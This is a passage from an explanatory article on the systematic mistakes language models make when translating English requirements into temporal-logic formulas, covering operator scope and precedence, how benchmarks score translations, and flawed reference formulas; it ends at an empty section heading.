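# Systematic errors of language models in translating requirements into temporal logic

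## Temporal logic and the task of translating into it

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must hold along a sequence of states over time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying programs. Engineers now use it to write requirements such as "every request is eventually granted" in a form that software can check. Translating the English into a formula takes specialists a long time, so researchers have been trying to use large language models instead. The models produce plausible-looking formulas, but many of these do not match the requirement's meaning, and the same kinds of mistake recur.

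### States, traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is either true or false at a given moment. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, gives light_on and door_open as examples. A state fixes which atomic propositions are true at one moment, so it can be written as the set of true propositions. If light_on and door_open are the only propositions, {door_open} is the state in which the door is open and the light is off. A trace is a sequence of states, numbered from 0. In standard LTL, a trace never ends. It is usually written as a finite beginning followed by a part that repeats forever, as in *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022).

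Formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then), and with operators for time. Each formula is true or false at each position of a trace. Jackson (2023), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, defines the main operators like this, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

| Formula | Name | True at position i exactly when |
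|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| F φ | future, or "eventually" | φ is true at some position j ≥ i |
| G φ | globally, or "always" | φ is true at every position j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to j − 1 |

The future here includes the present, so if p is true now, then F p is true now. φ U ψ requires ψ to come true at some point. The operator W ("weak until") drops that condition, so φ W ψ is also true if φ holds forever.

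A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. Operators can be nested, and their order affects the meaning. G F p means that p is true infinitely often, while F G p means that from some point on p is always true. If p alternates between true and false, the trace satisfies G F p but violates F G p.

Four more operators look back along the trace. FBK's *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (2019), which documents a widely used verification tool, defines them as follows:

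- Y φ ("yesterday") is true when φ was true one position earlier, and it is false at position 0.
- O φ ("once") is true when φ is true now or was true at some earlier position.
- H φ ("historically") is true when φ is true now and was true at every earlier position.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true when ψ is true now or was true at some earlier position, and φ has been true at every position after that one, up to and including the present.

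Signal temporal logic (STL) is similar to LTL but describes numerical signals, such as speed or temperature, that vary over continuous time. Its operators have time intervals, so G[0,10](speed < 50) requires the speed to stay below 50 for the next ten units of time.

### One formula on two traces

The stock example of an LTL requirement is "if there is a request, a grant eventually follows", and its formula is G(request → F grant). The arrow is the implication of ordinary propositional logic, which has this truth table:

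| φ | ψ | φ → ψ |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The implication φ → ψ is equivalent to ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. It is therefore true whenever φ is false, and an implication that is true only because φ never holds is called vacuously true.

In *Linear Temporal Logic I*, Fleuriot explains that the request formula holds if, for every position j where request is true, grant is true at some position k ≥ j. For example, it holds on a trace where a request arrives at position 0, a grant comes at position 2, and nothing happens afterwards.

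| Position | True propositions | F grant | request → F grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | true (grant at 2) | true |
| 1 | none | true (grant at 2) | true |
| 2 | grant | true (grant now) | true |
| 3 and later | none | false | true |

The last column is true at every position, so G(request → F grant) is true at position 0 and the trace satisfies the formula. From position 3 on, F grant is false, but the implication still holds because request is false too.

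Now suppose that the system grants the request at position 0 promptly, receives another at position 2, and then does nothing for ever.

| Position | True propositions | F grant | request → F grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | true (grant at 1) | true |
| 1 | grant | true (grant now) | true |
| 2 | request | false | **false** |
| 3 and later | none | false | true |

One false entry makes the G-formula false at position 0. The grant at position 1 does not satisfy the later request, because F covers only the current and later positions.

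The formula also allows a single grant to answer several requests, and it allows grants without any request. It does not require the request to stay active until a grant occurs. Jackson's slides give a stricter version that adds this requirement, G(request → (request U grant)). The satisfying trace above violates the stricter version because neither request nor grant is true at position 1.

Real observations are finite, so some versions of LTL use finite traces. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser game that teaches LTL, uses one such version. On a finite trace that ends right after the unanswered request at position 2, the formula is false because there is no later state in which a grant could come. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) instead treats the finite trace as the beginning of a longer run and uses three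 verdicts: true, false and unknown. The verdict at position 2 is then "unknown", and for this formula it stays unknown however long one watches, because a missing grant may still arrive and a new request may still go unanswered.

### Which operator applies first

Removing the brackets from G(request → F grant) changes its meaning. By the usual convention, X, F, G and ¬ bind most tightly, then U and W, then ∧ and ∨, and finally →. Jackson's example is F p ∧ G q → ¬p U r, which abbreviates ((F p) ∧ (G q)) → ((¬p) U r). So G request → F grant means (G request) → (F grant), which requires a grant at some point only if request is true at every position. The second trace above satisfies this formula despite its ignored request, because request is not true at every position there.

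This exact form appears in published material. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that asks a language model for a formula and lets the user correct parts of it. The tool's basic prompt includes two solved examples, one of which translates "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as G r → F g. By the usual convention, that formula is wrong. It is correct only if the reader or parser applies G to the whole implication.

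This convention is usual but not universal. Finkbeiner (2022), in *LTL operator precedence rules*, told students that the order in the course's lecture notes did not match popular textbooks. Finkbeiner changed the notes so that operators with one argument bind more tightly than operators with two, and warned that this altered the reading of formulas in an exercise already handed out. In the CTL notation on the syntax page of LTSmin, another verification tool, U binds less tightly than the arrow. CTL is a related logic for branching time. LTSmin's order groups a → b U c as (a → b) U c, while Jackson's groups it as a → (b U c). A fully bracketed formula has the same reading under either order.

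### What the formulas are for

Most uses of LTL fall under model checking, synthesis or runtime monitoring. In model checking, a program determines whether every possible run of a described system satisfies a formula. If some run does not, the model checker nuXmv prints a counterexample, a trace that makes the formula false. In synthesis, a program builds a system that satisfies the formula. In runtime monitoring, a program watches a real system as it runs and raises an alarm if it violates the formula. People also use LTL in robotics and planning, and security researchers write access-control and privacy policies in it.

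All of these tools take the formula as given, so a bad translation can go unnoticed. Suppose a system sometimes drops the second request, and an engineer checks it against (G request) → (F grant). The model checker correctly reports that the formula holds, even though the system drops requests. The formula is too weak because it accepts traces that the requirement forbids. A monitor using the same formula would not flag the dropped requests, and a synthesis tool could build a system that drops them.

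A formula can also be too strong, rejecting traces that the requirement allows. G(request → X grant) requires the grant at the next step, so it rejects the first trace above. This mistake is easier to notice in model checking, because the tool may print a counterexample that an engineer can recognise as harmless. A formula that is too weak produces no such counterexample. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) write in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* that a small deviation in a security rule about authentication or authorization can lead tools to "analyze or enforce the wrong property".

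Translating requirements into LTL is error-prone for people too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports several misconceptions about what formulas mean, found through three written surveys and a round of talk-aloud sessions with researchers and learners.

### From English to a formula

The input to the translation task is an English requirement, usually a single sentence, and the output is a formula. For one benchmark, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts to supply sentences that would be hard for a neural network. A typical item is "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand", which the expert translated as (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)). This formula means that if b ever becomes true, then b stays false until a state in which a is true and b is still false. The benchmark treats each expert's formula as the correct translation, called the reference formula.

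The letters a and b in that sentence make the task easier because they are already atomic propositions. Requirements documents do not label their propositions this way. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from seven real specification documents. Each model had to choose the propositions itself and explain which phrase of the requirement had become which part of the formula.

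Choosing propositions is a separate skill. A sentence saying that Mary will neither join the team nor play the flute should become ¬p ∧ ¬q, where p stands for joining the team and q for playing the flute, but in tests by Danso and colleagues several models turned the whole sentence into a single proposition. A tool whose description of the system tracks the two facts separately cannot use that translation, even though it is not false. With a minimal prompt, the models' F1 scores for finding the right propositions, which penalise both missing and superfluous ones, ranged from 25% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 79% (Gemini 1.5 Flash). With a detailed prompt, every model scored above 77%.

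For their main translation tests, though, Danso and colleagues supplied the propositions, because they wanted a program to decide whether the model's formula and the reference formula are equivalent, that is, true on exactly the same traces. That comparison is meaningless if one formula uses p and q and the other uses team_joined.

### Errors, bad syntax and ambiguity

A benchmark can mark an output as wrong for largely unrelated reasons. Sometimes the formula is a mistranslation that no reasonable reading of the sentence supports. For example, (G request) → (F grant) mistranslates "every request is eventually followed by a grant" because it requires a grant only if the request holds forever.

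Sometimes the output is not a formula, because a bracket is missing or an operator lacks an argument. No trace satisfies or violates such a string, so it has no meaning to compare with the requirement, and any parser will reject it. Danso and colleagues report these cases separately, together with outputs that use the wrong propositions. Averaged over models and prompts, only about half of the outputs in their data were well-formed LTL. Results varied widely, with a Claude Sonnet model reaching 99.65% in one setting of their test with past operators, and all seven models in the main tests are much weaker than current ones. A string can also parse in a way its writer did not intend. For example, Spot reads GFa as G(F(a)), even if the writer meant it as the name of a proposition.

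The remaining cases are ambiguous sentences, where the model picked one reading and the benchmark another. Cosler and colleagues count at least 9 of these among their 36 sentences, including "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where b is true now or one step later, but the tool produced G(a → X X b), where b is true exactly two steps later. A third reading seems at least as natural, with b true in both of the next two states, or G(a → (X b ∧ X X b)). No two of these formulas are equivalent, and the English wording doesn't determine which is right.

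Some apparent ambiguities do not affect the meaning. Cosler and colleagues also list "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which one can bracket as (a U b) ∨ G a or as a U (b ∨ G a). These two formulas are equivalent.

How a study treats ambiguity affects its error rate. Cosler and colleagues accepted only the reading that the expert had in mind. With the basic prompt and no human corrections, the best model, OpenAI's Codex, got 16 of 36 translations right, and some of the 20 failures may be defensible readings. Newcomb and Ochoa instead used their reference formulas as guides and judged by hand whether each output matched the requirement. This method is fairer to unexpected but sensible formulas, but it relies more on the grader's judgment.

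## How translation errors are detected and counted

Studies report very different error rates for similar models, partly because some sentences are ambiguous. The studies also differ in how they compare a formula with the reference, whether they tell the model which propositions to use, and what they do with outputs that a program cannot check. Some reference formulas are also wrong.

### Comparing text and comparing meaning

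The simplest scoring method is string match, which accepts a translation only if its text is identical to the reference formula. It rejects many correct translations, because the same requirement can usually be written in LTL in several ways. For "No more than one thread can have the lock", Danso and colleagues expected ¬(x1 ∧ x2), but a model wrote a longer formula that went through the cases one by one. A full list of the permitted cases would be (x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2). This is equivalent to the short formula, but string match would mark it wrong.

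String match and equivalence checking can give very different scores. In *VERIFY*, Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026) built a dataset of more than 200,000 formulas, each with an English description set in one of 13 areas, such as home automation or medical devices. They fine-tuned five existing models, training them further on this dataset, and scored the translations both ways. The formulas from the best model, DeepSeek Coder, matched the reference text in 5.4% of cases and were equivalent to the reference in 31.5%. String match would therefore have rejected more than four fifths of its correct translations.

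Even 31.5% is low, partly because these requirements are hard. The average formula in the dataset contains nearly ten temporal operators, and the average description is 55 words long. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model translated 35% of the least deeply nested formulas correctly, but only 15% of the most deeply nested ones.

A model checker can decide whether two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent. The user gives it a system that puts no restrictions on the propositions, so every possible trace is one of its runs, and the model checker tests whether φ ↔ ψ ("φ if and only if ψ") holds on all of them. Any counterexample is a trace on which one formula is true and the other false. Danso and colleagues used NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv, for this check, and Quansah and colleagues used Spot.

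Some checkers fall between string match and a full equivalence test. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one that rewrites both formulas into a standard form and compares the results. It allows for the order of arguments and for De Morgan's laws, which turn ¬(a ∧ b) into ¬a ∨ ¬b. If it applies no other rules, it will treat G a ∧ G b and G(a ∧ b) as different, although they are equivalent. Error rates from such a checker may be somewhat too high.

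Equivalence is also all-or-nothing, so a formula with one wrong operator scores zero, as does one unrelated to the requirement. Quansah and colleagues suggest also measuring how many edits would turn the generated formula's structure into the reference formula's. This would show how close a wrong formula came, though a single edit can change the meaning completely.

### Telling too weak from too strong

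A finer test checks whether each formula entails the other. One formula entails another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, the test could compare the reference G(request → F grant) with a model's formula (G request) → (F grant).

The reference entails the model's formula. If a trace satisfies the reference and request is true at every position, then request is true at position 0, so a grant must come at some point and the model's formula is true. If request is false at some position, then G request is false and the model's formula is vacuously true.

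The reverse does not hold. The earlier trace with the unanswered request at position 2 satisfies the model's formula but violates the reference. The model's formula is therefore too weak. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| Reference entails model's formula | Model's formula entails reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equivalent |
| yes | no | too weak |
| no | yes | too strong |
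| no | no | too weak on some traces and too strong on others |

### Example traces and human judges

Researchers can also score a translation without comparing it to a reference formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that supplies two traces with each requirement, one that satisfies it and one that violates it. A translation passes if it is true on the first and false on the second. English and colleagues point out that a translation tool could use such traces to check and improve its own output.

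However, a wrong formula can still classify both traces correctly. Suppose the requirement is again "every request is eventually granted", the good trace has a request at position 0 and a grant at position 1, and the bad trace has a request at position 0 and nothing else. The formula F grant passes this test, although it would also accept a system that grants one request and ignores all later ones.

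With human grading, as in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, the risk is instead that experts can approve doubtful formulas. For example, Cosler and colleagues' tool translated the requirement that, "globally", two grants "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed" as G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a), and they call this translation correct. Because the until-formula is inside G, it must be true at every position, so the permission a must keep recurring forever. The ban on simultaneous grants also returns whenever a is false. Many readers would instead take the requirement to mean that one permission lifts the ban for good.

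### Why scoring needs a fixed list of propositions

An equivalence check works only if both formulas use the same propositions. Renaming solves the problem when a model has written req for request, but not when it has divided the sentence differently, as in the example about Mary and the flute. Danso and colleagues' prompt therefore includes a list that assigns a name such as x1 to each relevant phrase, but many models did not follow it strictly.

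When the models had to find the propositions on their own, they missed a quarter of the expected ones even with the detailed prompt. Of the errors, 65% were propositions with the wrong meaning and 29% captured only part of the phrase.

Quansah and colleagues sorted 100 incorrect formulas from their fine-tuned Llama 3 model by the main mistake in each. Of these, 69 had a wrong or misplaced operator. In 17, the model left out or invented a proposition. Another 9 made sense but did not fit the definitions of the propositions, and 5 were malformed.

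They also trained and tested the model without the definitions of the propositions, and the share of equivalent formulas fell from 28.2% to 7.7%. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because without the definitions the model has to guess which letter the reference uses for which event, such as p for a successful login and q for a security prompt.

VLTL-Bench separates the choice of propositions from the choice of operators. In its easier task, placeholders stand for the events, as in "prop_1 must keep holding until prop_2 holds infinitely often", so the model only has to get the logic right. In the full task, the system must also find the events in an ordinary sentence and connect them to the names used in a simulated warehouse, traffic system or rescue operation. The prompting method of Cosler and colleagues, used with GPT-4.1-mini, scored between 88% and 92% on the easier task and between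 30% and 35% on the full one. A small T5 model trained for the task fell from 100% to between 46% and 60%.

The hardest step was connecting phrases to names. In the warehouse, for instance, "long chair" stands for bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for wine_glass. When English and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini nine worked examples, it named 24% of the warehouse propositions correctly and got the complete set right for only 8% of the sentences. But the model partly has to guess the names, because even the prompt with a description of the warehouse mentions only categories such as "item" and "location", without the names in each category. A model that understands "long chair" may therefore still write chair instead of bench.

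The scores for the full task may even be too high. They are almost identical to the results of the two-trace test, which suggests that English and colleagues scored the full task with that test. In the warehouse, 46% of the T5 system's formulas passed, although no model using the same naming prompt found the complete set of propositions for more than 8% of the sentences. If both figures are right, most of the formulas that passed contained at least one wrong proposition.

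### What Danso and colleagues measured

Danso and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), three from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Translation was one of several tasks:

| Task | Material | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Find the propositions | 144 sentences | F1 score of 25% to 81%, by model and prompt |
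| Decide whether a formula is well-formed | 299 formulas | 45% to 84% correct |
| Translate into LTL with future operators | 306 sentences from *Little Tricky Logic*, 141 from textbooks and papers | 15% to 64% equivalent, as reported |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 306 formulas | 42% to 100% correct |
| Write a satisfying and a violating trace | 306 formulas | 44% to 75% correct |

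A sixth task repeated the translation test with 294 sentences about the past.

Danso and colleagues used three prompt formats. The minimal prompt lists the operator symbols. The detailed prompt adds a grammar and defines every operator except "until", which it only names. The Python prompt presents the task as programming. It contains a class for each operator and a program that evaluates formulas on traces, and the model has to fill in the missing formula. The researchers tested each format without examples, with three examples, and without examples but with a request that the model revise its first answer. Not every model received every format. In the main translation test, for example, only the Claude and Gemini models received the Python prompt.

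Danso and colleagues conclude that models recognise correct behaviour more easily than they write formulas, because scores were generally higher on the trace tasks. This comparison is not quite fair, because deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula is a yes-or-no question. Guessing therefore scores about 50% on the trace tasks but almost never produces a correct formula. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did far better than guessing, answering every trace question correctly with the Python prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 66%, even with the evaluation program included in the same prompt.

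#### The 24% figure

The paper's main result is that, averaged over all settings, only 24.37% of the translations were equivalent to the reference. The results in its appendix do not support this figure, because the rates reported there for 42 combinations of model, prompt format and way of asking average 36.0%.

Even that average is probably too low because of how the paper counts outputs that NuSMV could not compare with the reference. The paper labels these outputs, which are malformed or use the wrong propositions, "not meaningful". Danso and colleagues write that they exclude them from the accuracy figures, but for two models the reported percentages make sense only if most of them count as failures. With three examples and the Python prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 269 equivalent formulas, 145 non-equivalent ones and 456 "not meaningful" ones. The paper reports a rate of 33.29%,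 but the equivalent formulas make up 65% of the 414 that NuSMV could check.

The table below compares each model's average reported rate with the share of its checkable formulas that were equivalent, calculated from the counts in the appendix.

| Model | "Not meaningful" outputs | Average rate as reported | Equivalent among checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 62% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 61% | 60% |
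| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 27% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 52% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57% | 24% | 47% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3% | 39% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 23% | 23% |

For five of the seven models, the two rates are nearly the same. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the second rate is about twice the first. Over all models, 7,442 of the 15,744 checkable formulas (47%) were equivalent to the reference.

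Leaving out uncheckable outputs can overstate a model's accuracy, since a malformed formula is useless to the person who asked for it. But most of the uncheckable outputs here are unlikely to be real failures. The test had 447 sentences. For five models, each combination of settings has between 365 and 436 outputs, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each has between 762 and 875. The surplus is close to the number of sentences, which suggests that most sentences were entered twice, once in a form that NuSMV could not use. These two models account for 94% of all "not meaningful" outputs. Even divided by all 447 sentences, Claude's 269 equivalent formulas come to 60%, far above the reported 33%.

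The same problem affects the claim that only about half of the outputs were well-formed. In the appendix, the five other models average 95%. The paper's headline figures, 24% equivalent and about 50% well-formed, are close to the averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash alone (26% and 47%). Across the whole appendix, the figures are 36% and 75%.

The paper's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. The models made far more mistakes of meaning than of syntax, and even the best model got more than a third of the checkable formulas wrong. But "about half" is a better summary of how often these models were right than "fewer than one quarter".

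#### Too weak more often than too strong

Danso and colleagues also report that the reference entailed the model's formula in 34.45% of cases, and the model's formula entailed the reference in 31.51%. They read this as "a tendency toward over-specification", meaning that the models add conditions not in the requirement.

Under the paper's own definitions, the results show the opposite: the model's formulas were more often too weak than too strong. Both percentages include the 24.37% of formulas that were equivalent to the reference. Subtracting these leaves 10.1% that were only too weak and 7.1% that were only too strong. The same holds in the appendix for all three prompt formats, with gaps of 2 to 7 percentage points. The paper's terminology may have caused the confusion. It mostly uses "soundness" when the reference entails the model's formula, but one summary table calls this "completeness".

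The doubled outputs make the exact percentages unreliable, and the difference is small. Still, these data give no reason to think that the models' wrong translations are mostly too strict.

#### Security requirements

For a smaller test, Danso and colleagues took 56 security requirements from VERIFY, such as when a session expires or a user must log in again, and compared them with 56 sentences from *Little Tricky Logic*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. They ran each test with and without a list of propositions. When there was no list, they matched the model's propositions to the reference by hand. The table gives the percentage of equivalent formulas.

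| Way of asking | Security, with list | Security, no list | General, with list | General, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 37.5 | 44.4 | 53.9 | 48.1 |
| No examples | 53.1 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| No examples, then revision | 59.4 | 40.0 | 50.9 | 49.0 |

Danso and colleagues conclude that security requirements are 3 to 16 points harder and that a list of propositions helps more with them, but their results are mixed. With the list, the model did better on the security requirements in two of the three rows. Removing the list lowered the security score by 6 and 19 points in two rows but raised it by 7 in the third.

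The sample is also very small. The percentages for security requirements with a list all correspond to whole numbers out of 32, which suggests that only about 32 of the 56 outputs were checkable. If so, a single formula changes a score by about three percentage points. The clearest result is that a newer model still got roughly half of the checkable formulas wrong.

### Errors in the reference formulas

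All of these scores depend on the reference formula being right. Wang and colleagues found 114 English instructions that appear more than once in a widely used benchmark with conflicting reference formulas, which cannot all be right. A model that translates such an instruction the same way each time will be marked wrong at least once.

Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) introduced this benchmark in *NL2TL*. It contains about 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, so the 114 conflicting instructions can explain only a small part of any error rate. How the pairs were made may matter more. For about 15,000 of them, a program generated a random formula, GPT-3 then described it in English, and human annotators corrected the result. This took about 150 hours of human work, or about 36 seconds per pair. Chen and colleagues adapted the rest from two earlier datasets.

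Such a dataset can have its own conventions. One sentence requires that, if either of two propositions holds, "in response the scenario that (prop_3) shall be instantly observed", and its formula is G((prop_1 ∨ prop_2) → prop_3). The G operator makes the rule apply at every moment, although the sentence contains no word for "always", and "in response" together with "instantly" is taken to mean "in the same state". This translation is defensible, but other readings are possible. A model learns the expected reading by training on thousands of these pairs, but cannot reliably infer it from a few examples.

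This may partly explain why a fine-tuned T5 model, which is tiny by current standards, gets about 2% of the translations on this benchmark wrong, while the much more capable GPT-5.2 got 48% wrong when Wang and colleagues gave it twenty examples. T5 is unlikely to be that much better at English or temporal logic. Chen and colleagues found that T5's accuracy dropped from 97.5% on sentences produced with GPT-3 to 90.1% on instructions written by volunteers, which is consistent with T5 having partly learned the style of the dataset.

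Conventions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-5.2 surely makes real mistakes too, and the checker may have rejected some formulas that are equivalent to the reference. To measure each factor's contribution, someone would have to read the rejected formulas and decide which ones fit the English.

Expert-written references contain errors too. One of the 36 items that Cosler and colleagues collected is the sentence "a releases b". "Release" is a standard LTL operator. It requires b to stay true up to and including the first moment when a is true, or forever if a never becomes true. Written with "until", this is (b U (a ∧ b)) ∨ G b. The preprint of the nl2spec paper instead gives (b U (b ∧ ¬a)) ∨ G b as the reference, with ¬a in place of a. Two short traces show the difference:

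| Trace | Standard definition | Reference in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| b is true at position 0, then neither is ever true | false | true |
| a and b are true at position 0, then neither is ever true | true | false |

The standard definition rejects the first trace because b stops holding before a has occurred. It accepts the second because a occurs immediately, so b does not have to hold. The reference formula accepts the first trace and rejects the second, so neither formula entails the other.

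This item is one of the five that Cosler and colleagues could not translate with their tool even after three rounds of corrections. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of the sentences, but here the reference may have been the problem, because a model that produced the textbook definition of "release" would have failed.

Errors of this kind can spread from one benchmark to another. English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench from 43 templates, 36 of which are the sentence–formula pairs from nl2spec. They filled the templates with different events to produce more than 20,000 items. Unless they corrected the formula for "a releases b", every item based on that template contains the mistake.

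Another VLTL-Bench template has a different defect. It pairs the sentence "prop_1 must keep holding until prop_2 holds infinitely often" with the reference prop_1 U (G F prop_2), which is equivalent to G F prop_2. If prop_2 is true infinitely often, G F prop_2 is already true at position 0, so prop_1 never has to hold. Otherwise, G F prop_2 is false at every position, so the whole formula is false. A model that translated only the second half of the sentence would therefore receive full marks.

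In VERIFY, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote English descriptions of existing formulas, so a description may not match its formula. Quansah and colleagues reviewed 10,000 items themselves and found errors in fewer than 1%. A second language model, Llama 3.3, judged 18% of the dataset and rated more than 97% of those descriptions correct. A reviewer can easily overlook a misplaced operator in formulas of this length, and Quansah and colleagues warn that one language model may systematically miss the errors of another.

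## Operators that govern the wrong part of the formula

People write formulas on a single line, but a formula's meaning depends on its tree structure. Each operator is a node, the parts it applies to are its branches, and the atomic propositions are the leaves. An operator's scope is everything below it. A formula with a scope error contains the right operators, but at least one applies to the wrong part.

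### One line, several trees

The sentence "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" should become G(a → (c U b)). With the brackets in other places, the same symbols in the same order give (G a) → (c U b):

```
G(a → (c U b))          (G a) → (c U b)

     G                         →
     |                        / \
     →                       G   U
    / \                      |  / \
   a   U                     a c   b
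      / \
     c   b
```

In the left tree, G governs the whole implication, so the rule applies at every position. In the right tree, G governs only a. The rule then applies once, at position 0, and only if a holds forever. The two formulas differ on a trace where a is true once and nothing else ever happens:

| Position | True propositions | c U b | a → (c U b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | false | true |
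| 1 | a | false | **false** |
| 2 and later | none | false | true |

The false entry at position 1 makes G(a → (c U b)) false. But a is not true at every position, so G a is false and (G a) → (c U b) is vacuously true. The second formula is therefore too weak, for the same reason as (G request) → (F grant).

The formula (G a) → (c U b) is extremely weak because it is equivalent to (F ¬a) ∨ (c U b), so a single moment without a satisfies it, whatever the values of b and c. If a stands for something intermittent, such as a button press, the formula rules out almost nothing.

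Without any brackets, the string G a → c U b has five possible trees, and no two of them are equivalent:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| G(a → (c U b)) | Whenever a holds, c holds from then until b does. |
| G((a → c) U b) | b holds infinitely often, and c holds whenever a does and b doesn't. |
| (G a) → (c U b) | If a holds forever, c holds from the start until b does. |
| ((G a) → c) U b | b holds at some point, and before that, c holds at every position from which a holds forever. |
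| (G(a → c)) U b | b holds at some point and, unless it holds at the start, c holds whenever a does, forever. |

By the usual convention, the unbracketed string means the third formula.

### Missing brackets in prompts

The first solved example in Cosler and colleagues' basic prompt translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" as G a → c U b. Its explanation correctly turns "if a holds then c is true until b" into a → c U b and "Globally" into G. The last step then puts G in front of the rest without brackets, so under the usual convention G applies only to a.

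Their other prompts also leave out parentheses. One for smart homes translates "Lights are only on if somebody is in the room" as G l ↔ r. By the usual convention, this means that the lights are always on if and only if somebody is in the room at position 0. Another prompt translates "a and b never occur" as G ¬a ∧ b, which by the same convention means that a never holds and that b holds at position 0. To express that a and b never hold together, both G and ¬ would have to apply to the whole conjunction, as in G ¬(a ∧ b).

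Whether these examples are wrong inside the tool depends on the order in which its parser applies operators. Cosler and colleagues use "a standard LTL parser", for which they cite the Python package LTLf2DFA, but their paper does not state this order. The introductory example on the package's PyPI page, G(a -> X b), already has brackets, so it doesn't show the order either.

A wide reading of G would have precedent. The lecture notes that Finkbeiner corrected were for a course at CISPA, the German research centre where two of the nl2spec authors worked, but there is no evidence that the prompt followed those notes.

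There is also no evidence that the unbracketed examples caused translation errors. Cosler and colleagues report no test of the same prompt with brackets added. In one of their published outputs, G((a → X(X(b)))), G governs the whole implication. Either the model added brackets that the prompt's examples lack, or the parser applied G to the whole implication. The risk is greater for someone who reuses the prompt and passes the output to a tool that follows the usual convention.

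The grammar in Danso and colleagues' detailed prompt also has no rule about which operator applies first. It lists the ways to build a formula, such as "G" followed by a formula, so it allows all five trees for G a → c U b. Their Python prompt avoids the problem because the model has to write out the tree. G(a → (c U b)) becomes Always(LImplies(a, Until(c, b))), with each proposition wrapped in its own constructor. A program then converts the result into ordinary notation.

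This gives a rough test of how much brackets matter. Two models received all three prompt formats. The table shows the share of their checkable formulas that were equivalent to the reference, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 45% | 47% |

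Missing brackets do not explain most of these models' errors. If they did, both models should have done much better with the Python prompt, which has them write formulas as trees. Claude gained six points over the detailed prompt and Gemini hardly changed, leaving 37% of Claude's checkable formulas and 53% of Gemini's still wrong. Even Claude's gain may have another cause, since the Python prompt also contains a program that defines every operator.

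### Intervals counted from the wrong moment

In signal temporal logic, scope also determines the point from which a time interval is measured. When one operator is nested inside another, its interval counts from the moment at which the outer operator evaluates it, not from the beginning of the run.

In an example from Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, the instruction requires prop_2 to follow from prop_1 and "this scenario" to always hold for "the first 3 to 12 time units".

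- The reference is G(prop_1 → G[3,12] prop_2). Whenever prop_1 holds, prop_2 must hold throughout the period from 3 to 12 time units later.
- The model wrote G[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2). Between times 3 and 12 of the run, prop_2 must hold at any moment when prop_1 does.

The interval [3,12] belongs to the inner G in the reference and to the outer one in the model's formula, which has no inner G at all. Neither formula entails the other, as two runs with whole-number time steps show:

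| Run | Reference | Model's formula |
|---|---|---|
| prop_1 holds only at time 20, and prop_2 never holds | false | true |
| prop_1 holds only at time 5, and prop_2 holds only from time 8 to 17 | true | false |

In the first run, the model's formula misses the violation because it does not apply after time 12. In the second, it requires prop_2 immediately at time 5, although the reference allows a delay of three units.

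Wang and colleagues treat this as a plain error, but the English is ambiguous. "This scenario" could refer to the whole conditional, and "the first 3 to 12 time units" could well mean the first units of the run. On that reading, the model's formula is right. The reference may again follow a dataset convention that a model can't infer from the sentence.

Another of their examples, from a Llama model tested on SpaTiaL, a relative of STL with spatial relations, is less ambiguous. The instruction asks that, at some point between times 12 and 17, a period of ten time units begins during which one object overlaps another. The reference has the form F[12,17](G[0,10] overlap), while the model wrote F[12,17](G[20,30] overlap). The inner interval is counted from the moment picked by F, so the model's formula requires the overlap to begin somewhere between times 32 and 37. The formula's tree is correct,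 but the model used the wrong starting point for the inner interval.

### When the sentence has more than one structure

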